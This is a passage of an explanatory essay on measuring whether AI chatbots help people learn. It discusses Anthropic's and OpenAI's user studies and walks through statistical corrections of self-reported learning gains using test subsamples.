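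Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* describes a much larger study, in which an AI interviewed Claude users in 159 countries. According to DIGIT, 81 percent said that AI had taken a step towards what they wanted from it, but only 9.9 percent were put in the category of people it had helped to learn. That is far below the 58 percent who told Pew that chatbots help them stay informed. The two figures are compatible, because Anthropic sorted open-ended answers into categories such as productivity, learning and "cognitive partnership". Someone who said that AI helped her think through a problem might have learned a lot without being counted under learning.

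The study was large but may not be representative. It included only Claude users who agreed to an interview, so it probably missed people who had given up on Claude. An AI from the company that makes Claude asked the questions, which may have made people more polite.

The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* reports that people who valued AI for learning were three times more likely to worry about their minds getting weaker. They may have noticed themselves thinking less, or people who care about learning may simply be more prone to this worry.

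### Testing some of the users

A company can make its data more informative by adding tests. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes a system that finds moments in ChatGPT conversations when the user seems to be learning, and grades them automatically. It combines these grades with standard tests of abilities such as memory and critical thinking, and with exam scores where schools provide them. In March 2026, OpenAI was studying the system with nearly 20,000 Estonian students aged 16 to 18.

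The Durham University blog post *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* is sceptical of a company inventing a new measure to show that its product works. Exam scores would partly answer this objection, since OpenAI doesn't write the exams. The grades given by software need more checking because they reflect assisted performance.

As in medical trials, tests of a small group can also correct the reports of a much larger one. Suppose 10,000 users report how many points they think they gained on a 100-point scale, and the average is 20. The company also tests a random subsample of them before and after the conversation. These people report an average gain of 21, but their measured gain is 9, so they overestimate by 12. Subtracting this error from everyone's average gives

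$$20 - (21 - 9) = 8$$

The correction rests on several assumptions:

- The tested users have to resemble the rest. Choosing them at random isn't enough if many refuse. If the company invites 1,000 people and only the 400 who feel confident take the test, their gain of 9 may hide a gain of 4 among the other 600. The true average for those invited would then be 6.
- The test has to cover what people were reporting on. This is hard in everyday use, where one person asks about CRISPR and another about tax. The company would probably have to choose a few common subjects and write a test for each.
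- Testing must not change the reports. If being tested makes people more modest, the tested users' errors will differ from everyone else's.

The corrected figure is an average, so it doesn't show which users learned most. Without a comparison group, it also doesn't show how much of the learning the chatbot caused.

Adding the 10,000 reports can make the estimate less precise. Suppose the company tests 400 people, reported and measured gains each have a standard deviation of 15 points, and the two correlate at .3. The margin of error is about 1.5 points for the measured average of 9, but about 1.7 points for the corrected average of 8. The tested users reported one point more than everyone else, and the correction assumes that they also learned one point more. With a correlation of .3, the best guess is that they learned only 0.3 points more, which gives an estimate of 8.7 with a margin of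 1.4. Used this way, the reports improve precision about as much as testing another 40 people would. They would help more if they correlated more strongly with measured gains, or if the tested group were unrepresentative in a way that showed in its reports.

A company also needs a separate correction for each chatbot it compares. Suppose it releases a friendlier version, and users now report an average gain of 24 points instead of 20. If the company subtracts the old correction of 12 points, the gain seems to have risen from 8 to 12. But when it tests a random subsample of the new version's users, they report an average gain of 24 points and their scores rise by only 7. The new version therefore needs a correction of 17 points, and its users learned slightly less than the old version's users did.

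Thumbs ratings and satisfaction scores aren't in units of learning, so subtracting a correction from them won't show how much people learned. A company could test how much people typically learn in conversations rated thumbs up and in those rated thumbs down. If the difference is close to zero, as it could well be given the KnowChat results, collecting more thumbs ratings won't help measure learning.
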